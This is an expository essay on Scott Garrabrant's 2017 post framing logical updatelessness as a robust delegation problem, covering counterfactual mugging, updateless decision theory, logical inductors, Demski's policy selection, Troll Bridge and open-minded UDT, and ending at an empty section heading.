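# Garrabrant's "Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem"

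## Background: updateless choice and limited reasoning

Logical updatelessness is an open problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An updateless agent picks the response that looks best according to its prior, the probabilities it held before it observed or worked out anything further, without first revising them to fit what it has learned. Theorists can define an idealised agent of this kind for ordinary observations, such as how a coin landed, but cannot yet do so satisfactorily for facts that an agent learns by thinking, such as a distant digit of pi.

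Scott Garrabrant published "Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem" in October 2017, when he was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory behind AI safety. The post explains in fewer than 500 words why the mathematical case is so much harder. It argues that an agent planning for a future self that will know more mathematics is delegating to someone more capable than itself. It assumes the reader knows a thought experiment about a coin, the decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and some of the problems with assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

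### Counterfactual mugging

The thought experiment comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being who never lies and predicts decisions perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after tails, and nothing otherwise. (Nesov's own stakes were $100 and $10,000; later writers reduced them.) Omega explains all this to the agent, says that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $10.

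A policy is a rule that says which action to take for each thing the agent might observe. Only two policies matter here, and before the toss their values are easy to work out:

- Pay after tails: 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.
- Refuse after tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

After the toss, however, the agent can no longer win the $100, so paying only loses it $10. Nesov also rules out the obvious ways to justify paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. It also can't treat the $10 as a gift to a luckier copy of itself in a parallel world, because Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all such worlds.

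Some people think refusing is correct at this point, and their objections become more pressing once mathematics is involved. Either way, the same agent, with the same values, ranks the two policies in opposite orders before and after it learns how the coin fell.

### Wanting to bind oneself

In both standard decision theories, the agent updates first and then chooses. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, while evidential decision theory judges it by what it would be evidence for. As the reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, agents of both kinds refuse to pay when Omega asks, but would see the value of agreeing to pay if they could do so beforehand.

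An updating agent that hears about the game early enough will therefore want to commit itself to paying. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits a larger sum if it refuses to pay Omega. At the smaller stakes, any penalty above $10 would be enough, and the agent should be willing to spend up to $45 on the contract to stop its later self from doing what that self will think best.

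An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to change its own way of deciding. The updating agent fails this test, and can do so even in a problem without Omega. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that follows causal decision theory and is about to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Once the copy exists, the agent treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever that move is. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1. Before the copying, though, the agent can see that if it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the rewrite and each will get 2, so by causal decision theory it should stop using causal decision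 theory.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that letting agents modify themselves doesn't solve some problems because the modification comes too late. Suppose a blackmailer reads the agent's source code in the morning and the agent can first self-modify at noon. By causal reasoning, nothing the agent does at noon can affect what the blackmailer has already read, so it sees no reason to become an agent that refuses this kind of blackmail. Counterfactual mugging raises the same problem, because the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, when no commitment is worth making. It seems better to build the commitment into the way the agent chooses from the start. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, gives a practical reason from AI design: if a system will predictably rewrite its decision procedure as soon as it can, the work that went into the original procedure is wasted.

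### Updateless decision theory

Dai's proposal, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), was to leave out the update. The idea has relatives in academic philosophy (Soares and Fallenstein point to David Gauthier's work of 1994), but Dai's version, updateless decision theory or UDT, is the one that Garrabrant's post builds on. In the notation of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, slightly simplified, the rule is:

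π⋆ = argmax over π ∈ Π of Eₚ[u | π]

Here Π is the set of all policies open to the agent, u is its utility (a number for how good the outcome is) and p is its prior. Eₚ[u | π] is the utility the agent expects under p if its policy is π, and "argmax" selects the policy with the highest expected utility, π⋆. When the agent then observes something, it does what π⋆ prescribes for that observation. In the mugging, the policy of paying has an expected utility of 45 and the policy of refusing has 0, so the agent pays after tails. It doesn't need a contract, because it already does what the contract would make it do.

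The name "updateless" is a little misleading, because an updateless agent does respond to evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, which are drawn one after another. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red, and it is scored on accuracy. The best policy to choose in advance is to say 1/2 at the first draw, 4/9 at the second if the first ball was red, and so on, just as an ordinary updating agent would. Soares and Fallenstein make the general point that an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that updates, since a policy can prescribe a different action for every observation, but the reverse does not hold. The two agents choose differently only when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, usually because somebody is predicting it.

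The formula above is version 1.1 of the theory. Version 1.0 also works from the prior, but it chooses only the best response to the current observation, while 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that presses a red or green button, loses its memory of the choice, learns that it is now on its second try, and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. Under version 1.1, the agent compares complete policies and presses green twice. Under version 1.0, it has to guess what its other self does. If it assigns probability q to the other self pressing red, then red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above two thirds. The two selves can therefore settle on red and get only $5. Dai found this flaw and published the fix in 2010.

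The repair requires a lot of computation at the outset. If an environment shows the agent one of two signals at each of ten steps and lets it choose between two actions, then in Diffractor's formal setting the agent has 1,023 situations to plan for and 2 to the power of 1,023 policies to compare, a number with more than 300 digits. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement, points out that the agent does the whole calculation without reference to any input, and that if it remembers the winning policy, it has no further expected utilities to compute.

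### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent that can do all its thinking before its first observation must reason very well. The standard models implicitly assume that it reasons perfectly, because that assumption is built into probability theory.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. If the output depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, the uncertainty is empirical, and reasoning alone can't resolve it because someone has to look at the coin. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. It arises if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd and nobody has done the calculation. The people in the room then have all the information they need to find the answer, and lack only the time or computing power.

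Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", because a mathematical truth follows from anything. An agent that obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same goes for every other mathematical truth, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe to check. Theorists use the term logical omniscience for this idealisation, in which the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate it with Alexei, a video-game player who can hold the entire game in his head. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows exactly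 what each sequence of button presses will do.

Dai acknowledged from the beginning, in his 2009 post, that real agents are not logically omniscient. He called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem and used a "mathematical intuition subroutine" as a placeholder to supply the needed probabilities, without specifying how it would work. The placeholder does little harm in the coin version of the mugging, because the agent is seriously unsure only about the coin.

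### The mugging with a digit of pi

Omega can also replace the coin with a logical coin, a mathematical fact that the agent has not yet computed. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, Omega asks for $10. If it is even, Omega pays $100 to an agent that would have paid the $10 if the digit were odd. The post *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this variant "Counterlogical Mugging".

An agent that has not computed the digit will presumably think odd and even equally likely. Its expected values are the same as before, $45 for paying and $0 for refusing, and it has the same reason to wish it could commit to paying. The agent might then compute the digit and find that it is odd. If the argument for paying was sound with a physical coin, it is hard to see why it should fail because the agent learned the unfavorable result by arithmetic. A logically updateless agent applies the argument here too, because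 it is updateless about mathematical facts it learns by thinking as well as about observations of the world.

However, a logically omniscient agent using the UDT formula refuses to pay. Its prior gives "odd" probability 1, so the policy of paying is worth 0 × $100 − 1 × $10 = −$10 and the policy of refusing is worth $0. The agent chooses by its prior, as the theory requires, but that prior already includes the digit. Being updateless about the coin meant going back to a point of view from which both results were still possible, and this agent never had such a point of view about the digit.

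Making the agent unsure which mathematical theory is true is not enough either. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to do this with a universal inductor, a predictor that gives more probability to patterns with short descriptions. The digits of pi have a very short description because a small program can print them all. A sequence that matches pi for thousands of places and then differs takes far longer to describe, so a powerful inductor gives it very little probability. The inductor's probabilities therefore reflect the digits of pi even if no one has given it the axioms of arithmetic, and it cannot make sense of the case in which the digit was different.

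Unlike the coin, which could have landed heads, an odd digit of pi could not have been even. Classical logic gives no sensible answer to "what would Omega have done if the digit were even?", because anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein judged that no satisfactory account of such questions existed, and were not certain that one was possible.

### Logical inductors

The digit version needs the prior of a limited reasoner that starts out ignorant of mathematics and learns it gradually. The best-developed candidate is the logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps improving them. They describe it as a market in which each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the algorithm's probability for the statement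 on that day. The prices must prevent any trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy and can bear only limited losses from making unlimited profits over time. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many good properties from this condition alone. For example, if there is no quick way to predict late digits of pi, the algorithm learns to put about 10% on each possible value well before it can compute the digits.

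These guarantees concern only the long run. Bad prices in the first few days let traders make only a finite profit, which the condition permits, so one could replace the prices on any finite number of days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. Demski and colleagues say that its early beliefs "can be almost anything". This is a problem for an updateless agent, whose choices all depend on those early beliefs. Suppose the first price for "the digit is odd" is 95 cents. Paying Omega is then worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so an updateless agent with that prior refuses because of an arbitrary starting price. At these stakes, it refuses whenever the probability is above 10/11, or about 91%. Running the inductor for longer before consulting it should give a more sensible price, but if it runs for long enough it will work out the digit, and the agent will refuse because it knows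 the answer.

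## Garrabrant's argument: planning for a smarter later self is delegation

Earlier in 2017, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant described how an agent built on a logical inductor fails at a relative of counterfactual mugging. The agent chooses between payoffs of 5 and 10. It knows a bit that a much more powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. But an agent that learns the bit before choosing has no reason to take the 5 when the bit is 0. A good predictor foresees this, so the agent never gets the large reward.

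Garrabrant called this obstacle "No Updatelessness for Computations". *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, which followed on 27 October, is an attempt to explain why it is so hard to remove.

### The argument step by step

Garrabrant reasons roughly as follows:

1. In the toy models where theorists can define updatelessness, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only by observing the world. It is therefore as powerful at the beginning as it will ever be.
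2. The first self can choose the whole policy, and later selves can follow it without thinking. In effect, the first self is the only agent there is.
3. An agent that also learns mathematics becomes more capable over time, so its later selves are smarter than its first self.
4. The first self cannot hold a policy that covers everything its later selves might work out. It has to choose a complicated program instead, and leave the thinking to that program.
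5. In doing so, the first self hands control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand. This is a problem of robust delegation.

Garrabrant uses "robust delegation" for the way a limited agent might get a more powerful agent to do its bidding. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the other one, but it may struggle to keep control. Usually the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI, but here they are the earlier and later selves of one agent.

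In the coin version of the mugging, the first self needs a policy table with two rows, one for heads and one for tails, and a later self only has to look up the right row. An agent that will spend a year doing mathematics and then act on the results would need a row for every set of theorems it might have by then, including theorems about concepts it has not thought of yet. To fill in the right action for each row, it would have to do most of the year's work in advance.

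Garrabrant closes the post with an argument from reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable only if what its later self wants never conflicts with what its earlier self wanted. Garrabrant says this requires a single agent to stay at the centre of control throughout. That agent must be simple enough for the early self to follow, and the later self must keep following it even though it could follow something far more complicated. The later self must therefore be a powerful agent working on behalf of a simple one.

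"Only" is too strong. An agent that updates in the ordinary way also agrees with its earlier self in problems like Dai's urn, where nobody is predicting it. *Embedded Agency* describes Bayesian updating as the main known way to think of an agent as a single agent through time. Garrabrant's claim is much more plausible for problems with predictors, such as the mugging.

### The post's history

Garrabrant published the piece on the discussion site LessWrong and on a smaller forum for research on the foundations of agency. The first version called the cluster of problems "subagent alignment". An edit note on the smaller forum's copy records the name change, but the post's LessWrong address still contains the old name, so it also appears in the reference list of *Embedded Agency*.

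The old name is easy to confuse with "subsystem alignment", which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) used in December 2017 for a different problem, the risk that parts of a single system end up pursuing different goals. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) credits Garrabrant with reorganising its research agenda in 2017 into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

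The post gives three examples of robust delegation familiar from AI safety. Corrigibility means getting an agent to accept correction from its makers. Value learning is working out what somebody wants. In informed oversight, an overseer needs to know enough about how an agent did its work to judge that work properly.

A reader asked under the post why it is good to be counterfactually mugged, and Garrabrant answered with the argument from self-modification. The reader also asked whether it matters if the limited agent understands how the other agent becomes powerful, even though it can't predict exactly what will result. Garrabrant answered that some approaches, such as transparency and informed oversight, need some understanding, while others treat the powerful agent as a black box. Informed oversight assumes that the agent being overseen is the less powerful one, though not exponentially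 so. It is therefore an odd example for this cluster and not much help to an early self, which is always the weaker party.

### Counting policies

*Embedded Agency* surveys the four areas of the new agenda. It lists logical updatelessness under decision theory, as the problem of combining Dai's theory with logical uncertainty. But the argument of the 2017 post appears in the part on robust delegation, reduced to a remark about size.

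A policy is a function from the set of possible observations O to the set of actions A, written O → A. There are far more policies than actions, and the earlier, less capable self has to search through them. Demski and Garrabrant call this "a major problem" and cite the 2017 post in a footnote. The web version, MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, has only "This seems bad."

The number of policies does grow quickly. Suppose an agent makes three yes-or-no observations and then picks one of two actions. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, and a policy names an action for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 policies. With ten observations there are 1,024 histories and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, which is twice the number of policies in Diffractor's ten-step example. Each further observation squares the number of policies, while the number of actions stays at two.

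In the survey's part on decision theory, Demski and Garrabrant also object that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. A realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all the decisions. In the web version, they return to this problem when they discuss how a small agent could supervise a larger one, where the original agent again knows too little. These passages are closer to the 2017 post than the remark about O → A is, because they concern what the earlier self knows rather than how many policies it has to compare.

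### Too many policies, or a delegate nobody can predict

The number of policies doesn't explain why mathematical observations are harder to handle than coin tosses. If all ten observations in the example were coin tosses, there would be just as many policies. Garrabrant can call the empirical case easy because the toy models give the agent unlimited computation. An agent with limited computation can't compare 2^1,024 policies one by one, whatever its observations are about.

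Having many options doesn't always make a choice hard, either. Twenty books can be arranged in more than two quintillion orders, but most people can alphabetize them in a minute or two. Similarly, if the payoff after one history doesn't depend on what the agent would do after another, the agent can choose an action for each history separately. For ten observations, that means 1,024 choices between two actions. The agent has to compare whole policies only where something, usually a predictor, creates that dependence.

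In the empirical case, an agent that is short of time can also postpone working out the best policy. That policy depends on the prior and the utility function, not on how the coin lands, so a later self can compute it after seeing the coin, as long as the calculation doesn't use how the coin landed.

Leaving out a digit of pi is much harder, because the thinking that would improve the plan may also reveal the digit, as happens when a logical inductor runs for too long. This seems a better reason than the number of policies for thinking the mathematical case is harder, and it applies even with one digit and only two policies to compare.

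In the simplest cases, the early self can write down a rule that it fully understands, such as "If Omega asks, pay, whatever the digit turns out to be." This is too crude as a general rule, because an agent following it would also pay when Omega bets on whether 7 is odd. The early self already knows that 7 is odd, so paying on that bet would just lose $10. A better rule would have to specify which facts count as unknown, and at what stage of the agent's thinking.

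Other short rules have results that nobody can foresee. A mediocre chess player can write a program that searches for an hour and plays the best move it finds, and then lose to it. The programmer can't predict the moves, but knows what they are for and why searching tends to produce good ones. If understanding a delegate means predicting everything it will do, people understand hardly any useful delegates, because they delegate partly to get answers they could not have worked out themselves. *Embedded Agency* accepts this, and gives the example of someone who plans a driving route before visiting a new city but does not plan each step.

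A looser standard would be that the early self knows the rule and has good reason to expect the results to serve its goals. Garrabrant's fifth step works only if the early self falls short of this standard too, but he doesn't argue that it must. He does make a good case that an early self cannot check its later self's decisions one at a time. Researchers working on Vingean reflection and tiling try to answer the separate question of whether the early self could have general grounds for trust.

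The chess program is in one respect an easier delegate than a logically updateless later self, however, because it can use everything its search finds. The later self in the mugging has to pay even after finding out that the digit is odd, while still using the rest of its new mathematics to build better bridges or win more chess games. The early self's rule must somehow separate the discoveries to act on from the ones to set aside. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* attempts something like this by having a briefly run logical inductor choose how the agent will use what a longer-running one learns.

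### A later self and a new agent

In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018), the online post for that part of the survey, Garrabrant argued that a later self is comparable to another agent that one builds. Garrabrant admitted that choosing a successor does not look like a fundamental part of being an agent, but continuing to pursue the same goals over time does. For an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, the future self is "not privileged" and is just another part of the environment. Humans feel a large difference because they can change themselves over time much more easily than they can clone themselves and change the clone. Garrabrant did not think that difference was fundamental, and Demski added a note along these lines to the text.

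According to the same text, the comparison has a limit, because an agent that builds another agent "more directly" faces the problem of value loading, or getting the right goals into the new agent. The builder has to specify those goals and may not be able to write out exactly what it wants. An agent that keeps running already has its goals. It may still find that something it values has no place in its improved model of the world, but this is unlikely for an agent that is only waiting for itself to finish a calculation.

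So solutions to the other problems in the cluster may help less here than the shared name suggests. Delegation usually goes wrong because the delegate has different goals. In the digit version of the mugging, the early and later selves agree exactly about the value of every dollar. The early self would want the later self to pay, and the later self refuses only because it has learned that the digit is odd. A perfect solution to value learning would not resolve that disagreement.

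### Treating arithmetic as an observation

If one could turn the mathematical case into an empirical one, the early self might be back in the easier position it has in the toy models. A suggestion of this kind appears in the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, an essay arguing that updateless behaviour makes sense only given unusual claims about what exists. Dai commented that updatelessness about observations fits well with the view that all possible worlds exist, but that it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist too. He also noted that versions 1.0 and 1.1 of UDT do update on mathematical facts.

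The essayist replied by asking whether recognising a mathematical fact could count as just another empirical experience. Say that Omega asks for money because the twentieth digit of pi is even. The agent cannot check the whole calculation in a single moment. It might therefore be inside the computation that determines what it would do, wrongly believing that the digit is even, while in the real world the digit is odd and its decision to pay is earning it money. On this account the agent never has to imagine an impossible world, only a mistaken version of itself. (The comment gives the digit as 8. It is 6, or 4 if one counts the initial 3, so mistakes of this sort do happen.)

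Another commenter answered with a passage from Martín Soto's 2023 draft report, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. Soto argues that Omega can find out what an agent would do if a coin had landed differently by running the agent's algorithm on a different observation, without any contradiction. But if Omega tells a simulated agent that the digit is different, the agent can calculate the digit and notice that Omega's statement is false. Omega would have to falsify that calculation too, and Soto sees no principled way to identify which part of the agent's computation computes the parity.

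The essayist objected that some part of it obviously does. That objection is fair for a simple program with one routine for the digits of pi. It is less obvious for an agent that can compute the digit by several methods and compare the answers. The better the agent is at mathematics, the more of its thinking Omega has to falsify consistently.

The value of paying depends on how well Omega can falsify the calculation. If the falsification is perfect, the agent learns nothing by calculating, because it would get the same answer in Omega's simulation as in reality. It still thinks odd and even are equally likely, and at the usual stakes paying is worth $45. If falsified calculations usually contain a flaw that the agent can find, an agent that has looked and found none might think the chance of being deceived is one in a thousand. Paying is then worth 0.001 × $100 − 0.999 × $10 = −$9.89. The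 commenter who quoted Soto did not know which side would win such a contest. The essayist had already suspected that the idea might fail if the present self could hold the whole calculation in its head and the past self could not, which is the situation Garrabrant's post is about.

Even with perfect falsification, the agent has to start out unsure of the digit. A logically omniscient prior over experiences would include cases where the agent miscalculates, but none where the digit is different, and Omega pays according to the digit. The proposal therefore still needs a prior that is uncertain about mathematics, which is what was missing. The early self also still has the same table to fill in, since calling theorems "observations" doesn't help it list them or decide how to respond to each.

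*operationalizing fdt* has a similar gap in its attempt to define cause and effect among mathematical facts for functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. The agent would need some way to "forget" facts it already knows, or to go back to a time before it knew them. The post offers no specific method, though it mentions rewinding the agent to a past state. That would restore the agent's ignorance of the digit, but the agent would then have to plan with the reasoning ability it had at that time.

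## Should a less informed early self choose the policy?

Garrabrant's argument leaves an early self in charge of a later self that knows much more mathematics. One response is to accept this arrangement but limit the early self to thinking briefly, picking a short program and leaving the rest to that program.

### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Demski works this idea out in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Suppose the agent can run a logical inductor for n steps before it has to act. It then does the following:

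1. It runs the inductor for f(n) steps, where f(n) is smaller than n.
2. It uses the probabilities at that point to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and outputs an action.
3. It picks the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor on to step n, feeds the resulting beliefs to the chosen program and takes whatever action comes out.

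The early self can now write its policy as a short program instead of a table with a row for every set of theorems it might one day know. For example, "Take the action with the highest expected utility according to the beliefs at step n" is a complete policy that needs only a few lines of code. Demski points out that most of the interesting policies in the problems studied so far are about this simple and rely on the later beliefs for most of the reasoning.

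The list of policies has to grow slowly as n increases. If it grows too fast, many estimates will be poor, and the agent will often have overrated the policy with the highest estimate. With slow growth, a trader in the inductor's market can spot this pattern and profit by betting against the top-rated policies, which corrects their prices.

In the mugging with a logical coin, the agent pays if it can't compute the digit by step f(n). If n is 10,000 and f(n) is the square root of n, the agent picks its policy at step 100. If the digit takes 3,000 steps to compute, odd and even still look equally likely at step 100, and paying has an expected value of $45. By step 10,000 the agent knows that the digit is odd, but it pays anyway. If the digit takes only 50 steps, the agent already knows that it is odd when it picks the policy, so it refuses.

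A slower-growing f would also cover the easier digit. But an agent that picks its policy at step 10 may rely on arbitrary early prices and refuse the mugging for that reason instead. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that accepts muggings on easier facts has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Policy selection also handles a problem in which extra computing power hurts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take a small prize as well, and a predictor puts a large prize in the box if it expects the agent to take only the box. In a variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it can work out what is in the box before it chooses. An agent that acts on this knowledge takes the small prize as well, because its choice can no longer change what is in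 the box. The weaker predictor can still foresee this, so it leaves the box empty.

An agent that selects its policy early enough doesn't yet know what the predictor has done. If f(n) is small compared with the predictor's computing power, the predictor can repeat the selection and respond to the resulting policy. The early self can see this, so it picks a policy of taking one box.

The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. With the usual prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, if the predictor fills the box whenever the agent is at least 95% likely to take only that box, the agent does best by taking both prizes just under 5% of the time. This earns nearly $50 more on average than always taking one box. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to that probability, each percentage point added to the chance of taking both costs $10,000 and gains $10, so the agent should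 always take one box.

Sometimes the early self has to know very little. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it would prefer planting them to never having existed. Policy selection gets this right only if the agent picks its policy before it knows that it exists, so its first beliefs can't include sense data or axioms about itself.

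### Troll Bridge

Demski's agent occasionally explores, meaning it tries a policy at random. Without exploration, it might never discover that it was wrong to think an action is bad. In Troll Bridge, a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as part of exploration. An agent that starts out thinking crossing is bad will cross only when exploring, so it will see an explosion each time and never learn that it could have crossed safely on purpose.

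An agent with a high opinion of crossing also seems to fail, because of Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", and suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof and stop crossing except when it explores, which is when the troll blows up the bridge. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and from then on it stays off the bridge.

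A smaller f(n) only postpones the failure, because as long as f(n) keeps growing, even the early self eventually has time to find the proof. Demski had not checked the proof sketch in detail, and a commenter doubted it, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money really wanted to cross. Demski replied that this trader would lose its money as soon as the agent proved that crossing was bad, at least in a version of logical induction where the price of a proved statement jumps straight to $1.

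### When to stop thinking

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", though one that solves more problems than any other known trick. To use it, somebody has to choose f so that the agent picks its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the facts it should be updateless about. Demski's results describe long-run behavior and don't show how to make this choice. There may not even be a good time to pick the policy, since the agent might work out an easy digit long before it has sensible beliefs about anything else.

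One commenter suggested adding an even earlier stage to decide how the early stage should choose the policy. A second commenter, who had tried something similar, answered that extra stages give some protection but also give more power to a very early self that makes silly decisions. The second commenter thought the problem had no general solution, because an agent can know in advance exactly which facts to learn only if it has already thought about them, in which case it is too late, or if it is lucky.

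Demski's other complaint is that the agent can't revise its choice of policy. The chosen program may or may not be clever enough to work out what a better program would do and copy it. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be reflectively stable, but doubted that this approach would lead to one.

### Learning or committing

Choosing f is difficult because it involves a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the benefits of commitment. Knowing a digit of pi may help an agent in many ways it can't foresee, but it doesn't help when Omega asks for money.

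Letting the agent learn everything and decide afterwards what to use doesn't remove the need for the early self to choose. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, an agent that finds the digit is odd will decide to use the digit and keep its $10. A decision that doesn't depend on what the agent has learned is in effect made by the early self.

An updateless agent doesn't have to avoid information, however, since its policy can respond to evidence, as it does with Dai's urn. But the early self has to judge in advance which discoveries should affect which actions, and it may judge badly.

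The game of chicken shows how badly things can go when an early self chooses the policy. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. Say that winning is worth 10, swerving is worth 0 and a crash is worth −100. A driver who waits to learn the other's plan will swerve if the other has committed to driving on, so both have a reason to commit before they learn anything. An early self that is 95% sure the other will swerve expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 from committing to drive on. If both drivers have this prior, both commit and they crash. Thinking a little more about the other driver might have saved them, but given their priors, it looked safer to commit without doing so.

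### Evidence that the predictor leaves alone

The early self can often let its later self use evidence without losing the benefits of commitment. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives the example of a mugging with stakes of $1 and $2 that depends on a random bit. The agent may look at a second bit, which matches the first 75% of the time, before it chooses a policy. An agent that doesn't look and always pays earns 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. An agent that looks, and is willing to pay only if the second bit is favorable, earns 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 half the time and nothing otherwise, or about $0.63 on average. Looking therefore earns more, provided that Omega keeps the second bit fixed when it works out what the agent would have done if the first bit had been different.

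Demski and colleagues make a similar point with two versions of a biased-coin game. Omega picks the coin's bias at random, with all biases equally likely, and shows the agent some practice tosses before playing for the usual $10 and $100.

In Version A, Omega asks what the agent would have done after the practice tosses it actually saw. Under UDT, the agent should then pay if the probability of the losing side is below 10/11. Suppose all the practice tosses landed on the losing side. After eight of them, the probability that the next toss also lands on the losing side is 9/10, so paying gains $1 on average. After ten, it is 11/12, so paying loses about 83 cents on average and the agent should refuse.

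In Version B, Omega's chance of paying out the $100 equals the total probability that the agent would hand over the $10, across all the practice tosses it might have seen. Willingness to pay after one set of tosses now helps the agent after every other set, so it should pay even after a hundred losing tosses in a row.

UDT therefore lets the agent act on evidence exactly when Omega's counterfactual includes that evidence. This partly answers the worry about the early self, because a poor initial guess about the coin does no lasting damage in Version A. Demski and colleagues want bad early beliefs about mathematics to be equally harmless, but they don't yet know how to make an agent like a logical inductor reason this way.

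When the counterfactual concerns a mathematical fact, its contents depend on which of the agent's calculations Omega manages to falsify. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes two agents that know a certain digit is even. Omega simulates each of them as if the digit were odd. The first agent calculates the digit by a method so obscure that Omega misses it. Inside the simulation, this agent finds that the digit is even, realises that the situation isn't real and happily pays. The second agent uses an obvious method, which Omega alters, so it believes that the digit is odd and refuses. The first agent gets the $100 and the second doesn't, only because they calculate the digit differently.

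The post concludes that the problem is unfair and has more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds. That seems right for agents whose choice depends on the digit. An agent that pays regardless of what it calculates would get the $100 by either method, so the example doesn't show that logical updatelessness is a mistake.

### The repeated mugging and Lizard World

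In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski argues that an early self can have too much authority even over ordinary observations. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100 every week forever because of that toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid $100 after tails. Under the agent's prior, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 a week, so a UDT agent never stops. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world that it has known from the start isn't real. Demski expects readers to be even less comfortable if Omega uses a digit of pi.

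I don't expect this example to change the mind of anyone who is happy to pay the first time, because it is equivalent to one large mugging that the agent pays in instalments.

Demski's second example is more troubling. Suppose an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World rather than on Earth. The lizards reward agents whose policy is to update in the ordinary way, which includes refusing counterfactual muggings on Earth. If their reward is worth more than $45, a UDT agent will refuse to pay Omega, even after a lifetime on Earth without any sign of the lizards. A lower probability only raises the reward the lizards need to offer, to about $45 million if the probability is one in a million.

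The usual claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes. Demski thinks this is a lot to assume, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and a broad prior will include many strange worlds.

One answer is that a sensible prior would give such worlds hardly any weight, and that ordinary agents have the same difficulty. An agent that updates might also avoid apples all its life because it thinks a god will punish apple-eaters after death. But an updating agent can give a world less weight as evidence against it builds up, while the UDT agent keeps giving Lizard World its original weight even when it is certain that it lives on Earth. Another answer is that there may be equally many worlds that reward the opposite behavior. Some of these incentives will presumably cancel out, but it would be a remarkable coincidence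 if they all did. Good priors would therefore solve the problem, but nobody has yet specified what would make a prior good in this sense.

Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning, under which the agent uses UDT with a prior that lags behind its observations but eventually takes each of them into account. An agent with a lag of fifty weeks would pay Omega about fifty times and then stop. The rule resembles policy selection, and somebody again has to choose how long the lag is. Demski uses the rule to show that UDT can fail to learn, but he doesn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

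### Revising the prior

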